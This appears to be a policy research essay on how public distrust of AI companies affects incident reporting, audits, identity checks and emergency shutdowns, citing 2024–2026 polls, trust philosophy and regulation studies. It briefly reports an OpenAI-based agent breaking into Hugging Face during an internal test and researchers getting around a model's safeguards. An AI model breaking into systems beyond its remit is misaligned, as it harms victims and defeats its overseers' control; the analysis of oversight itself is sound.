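# How public distrust of AI developers limits which oversight mechanisms remain viable

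## What four oversight mechanisms ask of the public

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, began asking some users for a passport or another government photo ID before they could use certain functions. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need the physical document and may also have to take a live selfie, and an outside firm, Persona, holds the images. TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data.

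Incident reporting, audits, identity verification and emergency shutdowns all depend on people who are not employed to carry them out. People have to report what went wrong, accept an auditor's word, agree to verify their identity and put up with an interruption. Users who do not believe a company's assurances can refuse an identity check and go elsewhere, and the check does little good if many people refuse it. The question is whether public distrust of AI developers, the companies that build and offer large AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), leaves these mechanisms unable to work. An overseer is anyone who checks or restrains a developer, such as a regulator, an auditor, a court or an independent expert body.

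### Trust, distrust and trustworthiness

Trust in an institution is the expectation that it will act competently and in other people's interest when nobody can watch it. People who trust accept a risk. They can reduce that risk by monitoring, but past some point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, more monitoring means less trust. Oversight is a form of monitoring, so societies turn to it where trust is low. People still have to trust whoever does the monitoring.

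Philosophers disagree about what must motivate a trusted party. Annette Baier required goodwill, though that is an odd thing to look for in a corporation. Russell Hardin thought it enough that the trusted party has its own interest in keeping up the relationship, and Margaret Urban Walker allows even fear of penalties. If fear of a fine can make a developer trustworthy, good oversight gives people a reason to trust it, but if goodwill is required, oversight can only make the developer reliable. Defining trust in terms of expected conduct leaves this dispute open, which seems right here because a person deciding whether to hand over a passport mostly wants to know what the company will do with it.

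Distrust is the expectation that the institution will not act competently or in others' interest. It differs from having no opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers who have written on the subject accept that a person can be undecided between trust and distrust, so a survey that counts the undecided as hostile will overstate distrust. People also tend to withdraw from those they distrust, and when they sometimes have to rely on them, they keep as safe a distance as they can. This may describe many chatbot users, who tolerate the product but would resist giving its maker anything more.

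Trustworthiness is a property of an institution, whatever people believe about it. In the 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill based an argument on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. O'Neill called "more trust" a stupid aim, because investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had trusted too much. For O'Neill, the sensible aim is to trust only the trustworthy, which requires judging whether a particular party is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. O'Neill might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a person might trust a developer to keep a chatbot running but not to admit that its newest model misbehaved in testing. A poll that asks whether people "trust AI companies" combines these two judgments into one answer.

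On this view, distrust can be correct and useful. If a developer would suppress complaints, a customer who distrusts it and complains to a regulator helps everyone. Distrust can also be misplaced. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill discussed the Madoff case alongside that of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and so exposed their own and others' children to measles. So an oversight mechanism is not worth saving if it works only while the public trusts an untrustworthy developer, but it is a real loss when a mechanism fails because people wrongly suspect a sound overseer.

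Outsiders can rarely tell which case they are in. O'Neill concedes that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are and that expert institutions are opaque to everyone else. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. One kind comes from parties that make themselves vulnerable, like the shop that takes back socks without asking questions. A developer that volunteers to let an outside body stop its work would offer this kind of evidence, though rather less of it if a statute required the arrangement.

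### Obeying an authority and helping it

Legitimacy, in the descriptive sense that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this from the normative sense, which concerns whether the authority's power is justified. Legitimacy can outlast trust in whoever holds office. For example, a driver may think the mayor is a crook and still feel bound to pay a parking fine. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) argues that trustworthiness is at best necessary, and never sufficient, for people to believe a government is legitimate. An agency could be competent and honest, and people might still believe it has no right to decide which AI models they may use.

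Researchers disagree about whether trust is part of legitimacy. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, count trust and confidence in authorities as one half of legitimacy and felt obligation as the other. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, instead treat a government's trustworthiness and the fairness of its procedures as causes of legitimacy. These produce a sense of obligation, which then produces obedience. Keeping trust and legitimacy separate is better here because much depends on whether people who distrust an institution will still go along with it.

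Compliance is doing what a rule requires, while cooperation is giving help that no rule can easily compel, such as reporting a problem. Threats can secure compliance where an authority can watch. Tyler and Mentovich give the example of smoking bans, which work in restaurants and on aeroplanes, where other people can see the smoker. Coercion works poorly against conduct that is widespread and hard to observe. By that reasoning, a rule for a handful of AI developers with enormous data centres should be much easier to enforce than one that depends on what millions of users do at home.

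### Distrust of the developer and distrust of the overseer

People trust a particular party to do a particular thing, and whether they trust may depend on who that party is. For example, a nurse who sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose may think the company would ignore a complaint, but gladly send one to a health regulator. Her brother may pay for the same chatbot and let it read his tax papers, but hate the thought that a federal department could switch it off.

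The nurse distrusts the developer and trusts the overseer, and her brother does the opposite. She will report an incident if the report goes to the regulator, but probably not if the only route is a form on the company's website. He would show the company his passport without much thought and vote against a shutdown law. Plenty of people presumably distrust both parties, or neither. Evidence of distrust in AI companies is therefore little help in predicting how people would respond to an audit or a shutdown order without evidence of what the same people think of the auditor or the department.

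### What each mechanism involves

Incident reporting means telling an authority or a shared database about harm, or near-harm, that an AI system caused. A law can require developers to do this. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed one in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that covered incidents would have to reach the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. An incident is covered only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system that its operator offers to others. The breach that preceded the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, might not have been covered, because it began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Hugging Face, the victim, announced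 it. When no law requires a report, employees, users and victims have to volunteer one, and no law can make a user recognise a dangerous answer and make the effort to report it.

An audit is an examination of a developer's safety claims and practices by someone outside the company. The developer has to give the examiner access to its records, models and staff, which a law can require. Who may pass such a law is disputed in Washington. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing new third-party audit and incident reporting duties on developers, although a summary that one of its sponsors published in November says it would keep state laws that protect people better. The public becomes involved only after the examination. According to O'Neill, accountability both pushes institutions to behave and gives outsiders evidence for placing or refusing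 trust. An audit that only specialists can follow may push a developer to behave without giving the public that evidence.

Identity verification requires users to prove who they are, or how old they are, before they may use a service or some of its functions. The developer or its contractor usually runs the check, so people may have to give their documents to a company they distrust. Legislators can require companies to run these checks, as California did in September 2026 when new laws extended age checks to chatbots (McConvey, 2026, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*). This puts indirect pressure on users, who lose access if they don't provide a document. They can respond by leaving, switching to a service that doesn't ask, or borrowing somebody else's card.

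An emergency shutdown stops the training, release or operation of an AI system at short notice because someone has judged it dangerous. The developer's engineers carry it out when their company decides to or a government orders it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes Lieu and Moran's bill, which would require developers to keep a working means of shutting their systems down. The bill would also let Homeland Security order its use, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a separate power to block unsafe models. In a shutdown, users only have to go without the system, and voters have to tolerate a government that can force them to.

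Something close to a shutdown happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. If people refuse identity checks, they may therefore face broader shutdowns.

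| Mechanism | Who runs it | Who must act | What law can compel | What law cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A government department or a shared database | Developers, their employees, users, victims | Developers' reports on incidents that fit a legal definition | Reports from users and bystanders |
| Audit | An examiner outside the company | The developer during the audit, its readers afterwards | Access to the company and publication of results | Belief in the findings |
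| Identity verification | The developer or its contractor | Every user who meets the check | The company's duty to ask | Users' willingness to stay and show real documents |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer, or a government that gives the order | A small number of engineers | A working off switch and obedience to an order | The public's patience while the service is down |

The mechanisms also differ in how many people must cooperate for them to work. A reporting database may be useful even if most users ignore it, because one careful report can expose a fault that affects millions. Identity verification needs nearly everyone to comply, because if one user in ten gets round the check, that tenth probably includes the people it was meant to catch.

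### Three tests of viability

A mechanism is viable if legislators or the companies themselves can adopt it, enough people take part for it to work, and those who receive its results believe them enough to act. The adoption and participation tests have a rough parallel in research on policing. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, treat obeying the law, cooperating with the police and supporting policies that give the police more power as separate forms of support. Their list has no counterpart to the belief test, which is included here because, as O'Neill argues, an audit is worthwhile only if outsiders can use what it finds.

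Distrust could do damage at each point. Adoption might fail if voters object to a law that would give companies they distrust access to their passports, and their representatives drop the proposal. Participation might fail if users who see something alarming don't report it because they assume the company will discard the report. Belief might fail if a developer pays for its own audit, gets a clean result, and the public thinks it bought that result. The audit could be sound and still change nobody's mind, and people might believe only a damning audit of that company.

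### The opposite hypothesis

Distrust may instead strengthen oversight by creating demand for it. People who trusted developers completely would see little reason to pay for auditors or give a department an off switch. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on the political writings of Martin Luther King Jr., describes distrust as a confident belief that others will not act justly. She argues that it can move people to resist tyranny, which means distrust can lead to political action as well as withdrawal.

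Some recent events are consistent with the idea that public distrust of AI developers prompts legislation, but neither of the two examples here is clear evidence for it. Democratic lawmakers put forward a series of AI bills in the first half of 2026 under pressure from worried voters, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). But those voters were worried about what AI would do to their communities, and a person can fear a technology without thinking its makers dishonest. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but an alarming event can prompt a bill whatever the public thought of the company beforehand.

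O'Neill observed that British institutions had faced increasing accountability over twenty or thirty years, while polls generally showed trust in them falling. The usual response was to prescribe even more accountability, which O'Neill suspected was contributing to the distrust. But falling trust could just as easily have produced the demand for audits and inspections. The fall itself is also doubtful, because in a later talk O'Neill found little evidence of it in polls over time.

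The two hypotheses can both be true because they concern different tests. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may, for that reason, both support a shutdown law and refuse to show OpenAI her passport. A poll in which distrustful people favour strict regulation is evidence about adoption, but it doesn't show whether those people would file a report or believe an auditor who cleared the company.

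## Polls on trust in AI companies and in those who might oversee them

Most Americans have little confidence in AI companies, and slightly more of them doubt that their government can regulate AI well. It is less clear whether trust in the companies is falling, because the two most useful series of polls seem to conflict.

### How many people distrust the companies

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Of these, 38% answered "not too much" and 21% answered "none", which add up to the 59% usually quoted. Another 25% had "some" confidence, 8% had more, and 6% were not sure.

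The companies have the confidence of 8% of adults if people who answered "some" are counted as sceptics, and of a third if they are counted as believers. Both figures are fair summaries, but a headline that reports only one can give readers a rather different impression of public opinion than a headline that reports the other.

People seem to doubt the companies' motives more than their ability. CBS News (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,064 adults, interviewed by YouGov between 13 and 15 May 2026, what AI companies and developers were trying to do by encouraging the use of AI. 78% said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, and 68% thought they were trying to make people's tasks easier. At least 49% therefore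 believed both that the companies want power and that they want to advance science and medicine.

Some apparent distrust is unfamiliarity. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, published a poll of about 1,800 people in January 2026. Of those polled, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 30% viewed him unfavourably. Only 18% had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and 49% viewed him unfavourably.

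By comparison, 69% of respondents did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI in a survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, which Generation Lab ran for CNBC in the summer of 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that only 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the best-rated of the nine executives in the survey. Young people are more hostile to AI in other polls too, which probably explains part of the gap. But if respondents could choose only between "trust" and "don't trust", those who had never heard of Nadella may have chosen "don't trust" because they didn't know him.

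### Whether trust is falling

Pew had asked the public the same question about companies in August 2024. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence, and the share with none at all was 20% in 2024 and 21% in 2026. On this evidence, trust in AI companies did not fall over those eighteen months.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a slight drop in Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. In this research, conducted with Bentley University, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" in 2026, down from 31% in 2025. The drop ended two years of gradual improvement, but trust remained somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024.

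The Pew and Gallup series disagree less than they seem to. Pew has only two readings, one from before 2025 and one from after, so it would not show a rise and fall between them. In Gallup's series, trust has fallen since 2025 but is still slightly higher than in 2024, when Pew's series starts.

The questions also differ. Pew asks about companies that develop AI as well as those that use it. Gallup asks about "businesses", which include a bank that screens loan applications with AI and a supermarket that plans shifts with it. A cashier could easily become warier of her employer's software without thinking any worse of OpenAI.

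A longer series does show a decline, though over an earlier period. The public relations firm Edelman asks people in a couple of dozen countries whether they trust various industries to do what is right. In 2024 it reported that trust in AI companies had dropped over five years from 61% to 53% across its sample and from 50% to 35% in the United States. Most respondents knew very little about the industry at the start of that period, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so some of the decline may reflect people finding out who the companies were.

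The strongest evidence of a recent decline in trust comes from young adults. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Figures for one age group are less precise than those for the whole sample, but these changes are large. The share of this group who thought AI in general did more harm than good also rose, from 36% to 47%.

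Public pessimism about AI did not grow measurably between early and mid-2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In February and March, 42% of the 1,330 adults surveyed expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. In June and July, 39% of 1,320 adults did, a difference well within the margin of error. Most respondents took part in both surveys. The question was about the technology rather than the companies.

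Trust in AI companies is low and was probably higher before 2024. Since then, it has stayed roughly level among the American public as a whole, though it has probably dropped among adults under 30. The claim that trust is falling is therefore too broad. Pew conducted its latest interviews five months before the Hugging Face breach, so its figures would not show any later loss of trust.

### Republicans and Democrats have changed places

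The overall figure in Pew's polls stayed at 59% because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks the answers down by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53%, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%.

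Confidence in government regulation changed much more. In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats doubted it. Many people were probably judging the president. If so, the pattern could reverse when the White House next changes party, and an agency that depends on public goodwill may lose support among one party's voters and gain it among the other's without changing what it does.

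There are signs that opinion of the companies themselves now divides along party lines. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) for its May poll on corporate reputations that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had shifted to the right. Gallup also found that Republicans were the most trusting political group, although their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026. This is compatible with Pew's finding if Republicans came to view the companies more favourably after the 2024 election and have since become slightly less favourable.

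### Trust in possible overseers

Across both parties, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% between Pew's two polls. With samples this large, the rise is too large to be chance. The whole increase was in the share with no confidence at all, which rose from 21% to 26%, while the share with "not too much" confidence stayed at 41%.

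A longer series from Fox News shows less change. In 2023, 39% of registered voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36% in January 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this as growing doubt, whereas Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes opinion as largely consistent. The Fox News description seems better, because a three-point difference between two polls of ordinary size can easily come from sampling error.

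Politicians are no more trusted on AI. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to deal with AI. These are opinions about the politicians who write the laws and appoint the regulators, and someone who distrusts both parties may still trust a safety inspector.

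The most direct comparison of trust in AI companies and their possible overseers is from Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company. It had YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over, online, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Trust was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

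Anthropic paid for this survey, which asked respondents to judge companies like Anthropic. Those companies scored 15%, the lowest of any institution on the list, so the survey doesn't seem designed to flatter them. But Anthropic chose the questions and published the answers alongside a reminder of its own proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing. The finding that people prefer independent experts helps Anthropic argue for those proposals.

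Besides the 15% who expressed trust in AI companies, Anthropic's total includes people who answered "don't know", so the other 85% don't all necessarily distrust the companies. The question also concerns the right to decide, which brings it close to legitimacy. "Independent experts" is an appealing phrase that names no specific group. A real auditor has a client and charges a fee, and might not get the same 43%.

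Even so, the gap between 43% and 20% is too wide for wording alone to explain. It suggests that an expert body would start with more public confidence than a federal department, and a federal department with only slightly more than the companies. Yet 71% of the same respondents said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, despite low trust in it.

### Other countries

Britons resemble Americans in their distrust of AI companies. In October, Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people distrusted both the technology and the executives who promote it.

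Trust in AI regulators is higher in some countries than in the United States. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Nearly nine in ten Indians and about three-quarters of Indonesians did, compared with roughly one in five people in Greece. In the median country, a little over half did.

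Americans were more trusting in that survey than in Pew's domestic ones. In the spring of 2025, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The domestic polls found 29% with at least some confidence in the US government's ability to do so in August 2024 and 25% in February 2026. The difference in wording, "the United States" rather than "the U.S. government", seems a likelier explanation than a sharp rise and fall in opinion within those eighteen months.

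Trust in the technology varies similarly. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The real gap could be smaller, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach educated people in cities, who may be more favorable to AI than others in their country. Even so, an oversight mechanism that fails because of distrust in the United States won't necessarily fail for that reason in India.

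### What "trust" refers to

Pollsters use "trust" to mean different things, and these three polls do not measure what people think of AI companies. In a February 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 58% of respondents trusted AI itself not much or not at all (YouGov, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) asks how much of the time people think they can trust the information AI generates, which is a question about accuracy. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports that in a November 2025 Proof Strategies survey of 1,501 adults, 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, while 31% trusted information from the US government.

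Even polls about the companies can measure trust in different qualities. In September 2026, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked Britons how much confidence they had in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and keep them from being used to hack confidential data, which is mostly a question about competence. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans to rate the leaders of major AI companies, which is mostly a question about character. Both qualities matter to someone about to upload a passport, but character matters more when a developer has paid for its own audit.

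| Source | When | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | US companies' responsibility in developing and using AI | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | The US government's ability to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or no confidence |
| Gallup | 2026 | Businesses' responsibility in using AI | 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" |
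| Anthropic | November to December 2025 | Who can be trusted to make decisions about AI | 15% trusted AI companies, 20% the federal government, 43% independent experts |
| Labow | September 2026 | Which party would handle AI better | 39% trusted neither |
| YouGov | February 2026 | AI itself | 58% had little or no trust |
| GovTech | November 2025 | AI searches as a source of reliable information | 37% trusted them |

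### Using the product while distrusting its maker

People have kept using AI products despite distrusting the companies that make them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. The question changed from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do, but the new wording is, if anything, harder to say yes to. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows a similar trend, with the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives falling from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes rising use alongside increasingly negative views. The growth may not be steady, since the share of people who told Annenberg they used AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring of 2026 to 16% that summer.

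If 59% of adults have little or no confidence in the companies and 49% use chatbots, then at least 8% are in both groups, and the true overlap is presumably much larger. Annenberg's figures on privacy are better evidence that people use AI despite their concerns, because heavy users were no more optimistic than anyone else. Among people who used AI many times a month or almost every day, 69% expected it to harm personal privacy and data security, as did 69% of light users and 68% of people who did not use AI at all.

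Concern about privacy keeps some people from using chatbots. Pew asked the 2,502 adults in its sample who did not use chatbots why, and 54% gave concern about how their personal information would be used as a major reason. Lack of interest was more common, at 60%. Respondents could name several reasons, so it is hard to know how many of those concerned about privacy would start using a chatbot if that concern went away.

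The attitudes people express in polls are therefore weak evidence of what they will do when a company or an official asks something of them. People can also turn against something specific while their general attitudes stay the same. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, although views of AI's effect on the country barely changed.

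## Surveys and experiments on which oversight distrustful people support

Economic research from long before ChatGPT found that the least trusting people tend to want the most regulation, even when they think the regulators are corrupt. Such opinions can influence what legislators are willing to pass, even if they are a poor guide to what people will do. If distrust of AI companies instead made voters give up on oversight, legislators would have little reason to adopt any.

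### Why people may want more government when they distrust it

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) explains this with a simple model. Everyone in it grows up either honest or dishonest and may then start a business. Each business produces something worth between 0 and 1, and 1/2 on average. A dishonest owner's business also harms the rest of society, for example through pollution or shoddy goods. This harm, e, is greater than 1, so it always exceeds the value of what the business produces.

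People then vote on whether owners should need an official's permission to open. Officials cannot tell which owners are honest, and are no more honest than the rest of the population. Honest officials turn everyone away because they fear the harm. Dishonest officials sell permits, which honest owners refuse to buy. If the bribe is b, only a share 1 − b of dishonest owners have a business productive enough to cover it, so officials earn the most by charging 1/2, where b(1 − b) is largest.

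Suppose that nobody is honest and that e is 1.5. Without permits, every business opens and society ends up with 1/2 − 1.5, or −1. With permits, only the more productive half of the businesses can afford the bribe. These produce 3/4 on average, so society ends up with half of (3/4 − 1.5), or about −0.4. Even completely corrupt officials therefore prevent more than half of the loss, because the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses from opening. A total ban would bring the result up to 0, so people want even more control than they have.

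More generally, if α is the share of honest people, society ends up with about 1/2 − (1 − α)e without permits and (1 − α)²(3/4 − e)/2 with them. When e is 1.5, permits leave society better off if fewer than about 63% of people are honest. Above that share, permits mostly keep out harmless businesses.

Regulation also helps sustain distrust. Where officials sell permits, dishonest people can profit from both paying and collecting bribes, so families have a reason to raise dishonest children. Aghion and colleagues therefore expect societies to settle into either trust with little regulation or distrust with a lot of it.

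The argument depends on many businesses being unable to afford the bribe. A few very rich AI developers could presumably pay whatever a corrupt inspector asked. The inspector would then prevent nothing, and a distrustful voter would have little reason to want one. The model therefore fits oversight better when developers can't easily pay the bribes.

### Evidence from before the AI boom

Aghion and colleagues compared distrust in 57 countries with the number of steps required to open a business legally. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in this measure of regulation. The Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries typically had low trust and many steps. The correlation did not hold among poor countries alone, partly because some former communist countries combined high distrust with light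 regulation.

They also compared individuals within the same country, using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Among about 64,000 people, those with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of how much responsibility the government should take. This gap is small, but distrust of civil servants made no detectable difference to the same answer.

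In a 2006 survey in former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely than others to think that a planned economy, which the government would have to run, may sometimes be better than a market economy. People who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely than others to think so.

These countries also went through something close to an experiment, because their governments gave up most control of the economy within a few years, in societies with little trust. Between 1990 and 2000, hostility to competition grew there by half a point more, on a ten-point scale, than in the rich democracies. Much else changed in those years, but the difference remained when Aghion and colleagues controlled for unemployment, growth and inequality. If the same holds for AI, leaving distrusted companies alone would increase demand for regulation.

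Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation, but not as proof. They mainly measure trust with a question about whether most people can be trusted, which doesn't mention companies or officials. Pitlik and Kouba argued in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (2014) that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust both. Distrust of companies should make them want more regulation, and distrust of officials should make them want less. In data on at least 100,000 people in 37 developed countries, the effect of trusting strangers on support for government intervention depended on how much confidence people had in the state and in companies.

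Later work suggests that opinions of companies matter more. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government*, found that people wanted more regulation where they had less confidence in major companies, while confidence in the government made no difference. Czeglédi's explanation is that people overlook the ways regulation can fail. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, people expect it to fail and still prefer it to no regulation. A regulator's first scandal could therefore turn people against it if Czeglédi is right, but they should go on supporting it if they expected little from it, as Aghion and colleagues assume.

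Average opinion may also hide a minority whose distrust leads them to oppose regulation. Pitlik and Rode (2019) found in *Radical Distrust*, a study of 68 democracies, that trusting people held more moderate views on government intervention than distrustful people did. Distrustful people may therefore include some of regulation's strongest opponents as well as some of its strongest supporters.

### An experiment on AI rules in seven countries

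A conjoint experiment asks people to pick between packages whose features vary at random, so they have to choose between things they like, unlike in a poll that only asks whether they support AI regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

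Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. These features were combined at random, so the safety proposals as a group resembled the innovation proposals in every respect except their aim, and if people chose the safety proposals more often, the aim must have been the reason.

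People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44% of the time. These figures understate the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety roughly 61% of the time.

People preferred government over company rule-making by only about 3 points, which implies that those who had to choose between a government's proposal and the technology firms' proposal picked the government's about 52% or 53% of the time. Appearing first in the pair gave a proposal an advantage of nearly 12 points. The random design stops that bias from distorting the other results, but the comparison suggests that most people cared little who wrote the rules.

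Preferences varied by country. Chinese respondents favoured government rule-making by 10 points, Germans by 6, Britons by 5 and Americans by 3. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians preferred technology firms by about 3 points. The small American gap is roughly consistent with Anthropic's survey, in which Americans trusted the federal government only slightly more than AI companies.

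The gap in favour of safety also varied by country. It was more than 20 points in Britain and Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 points or less in India and China, where it could have been due to chance.

### Whether trust predicts support for regulation

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms clearly predicted the answer after adjusting for age, education, political views and other factors. If anything, people with high trust in technology firms were slightly more likely to agree. Views of AI itself made a much bigger difference, with people who saw it mainly as a risk scoring 0.6 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

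Trust did affect who people wanted to write the rules. The preference for government was stronger among people who trusted their government and weaker among those who trusted technology companies, though both groups leaned towards government, the second only slightly. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance and call it exploratory.

Older American data suggest that trust matters more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some of it, including AI smarter than humans and the data centres that could train such AI. Trust in AI companies was associated with less support for these measures, and trust in government with more.

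Bullock and colleagues measure these links in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A person one standard deviation above average in trust in AI companies was 0.27 below average in support for a slowdown and 0.11 below average in support for bans. A person equally far above average in trust in government was 0.23 above average in support for a slowdown and 0.20 above average in support for bans. As in the seven-country study, perceived risk was a stronger predictor than either kind of trust. Once Bullock and colleagues took perceived risk into account, trust in companies no longer predicted opinions on bans.

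In the raw data, people who said they trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28. But among people with equal trust in AI companies and in AI itself, those who trusted governments more were more likely to support one. The raw correlation is negative because people who trust governments more usually trust AI companies more as well, which makes them less inclined to support a slowdown.

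The measure of government trust also includes two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and a person could answer yes to both without trusting governments. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the link between trust in government and support for a slowdown fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

| | Lundgren and Tallberg | Bullock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
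| Date | December 2025 | May to July 2023 |
| Place | Seven countries | United States |
| Measure of support | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI |
| Trust in companies | No clear link | Less support |
| Trust in government | No clear link | More support among people who trust companies and AI equally |

Several differences between the studies could explain why their results disagree. People had two more years' experience with chatbots by the later survey. The countries may also matter, because Lundgren and Tallberg report only a combined result for the effect of trust on support across all seven countries, and Americans could differ from the rest. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) found that the forms of trust associated with a favourable view of AI vary across 24 countries, though it looked at whether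 people think AI is good for humanity.

Statistical adjustments can probably explain some of the disagreement about trust in government, because the positive link there depends on them. The disagreement about trust in companies must have another explanation, since it also appears in the unadjusted correlations. Trust in companies had a correlation of −0.41 with support for a slowdown in the American data and 0.04 with support for regulation in the seven countries.

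The most likely explanation is that the surveys measured support for different things. Someone who trusts OpenAI can readily agree that AI requires regulation, because she can imagine rules that OpenAI could easily follow. She has more reason to object to a ban on the systems it is trying to build. Asking the same people both questions would test this explanation.

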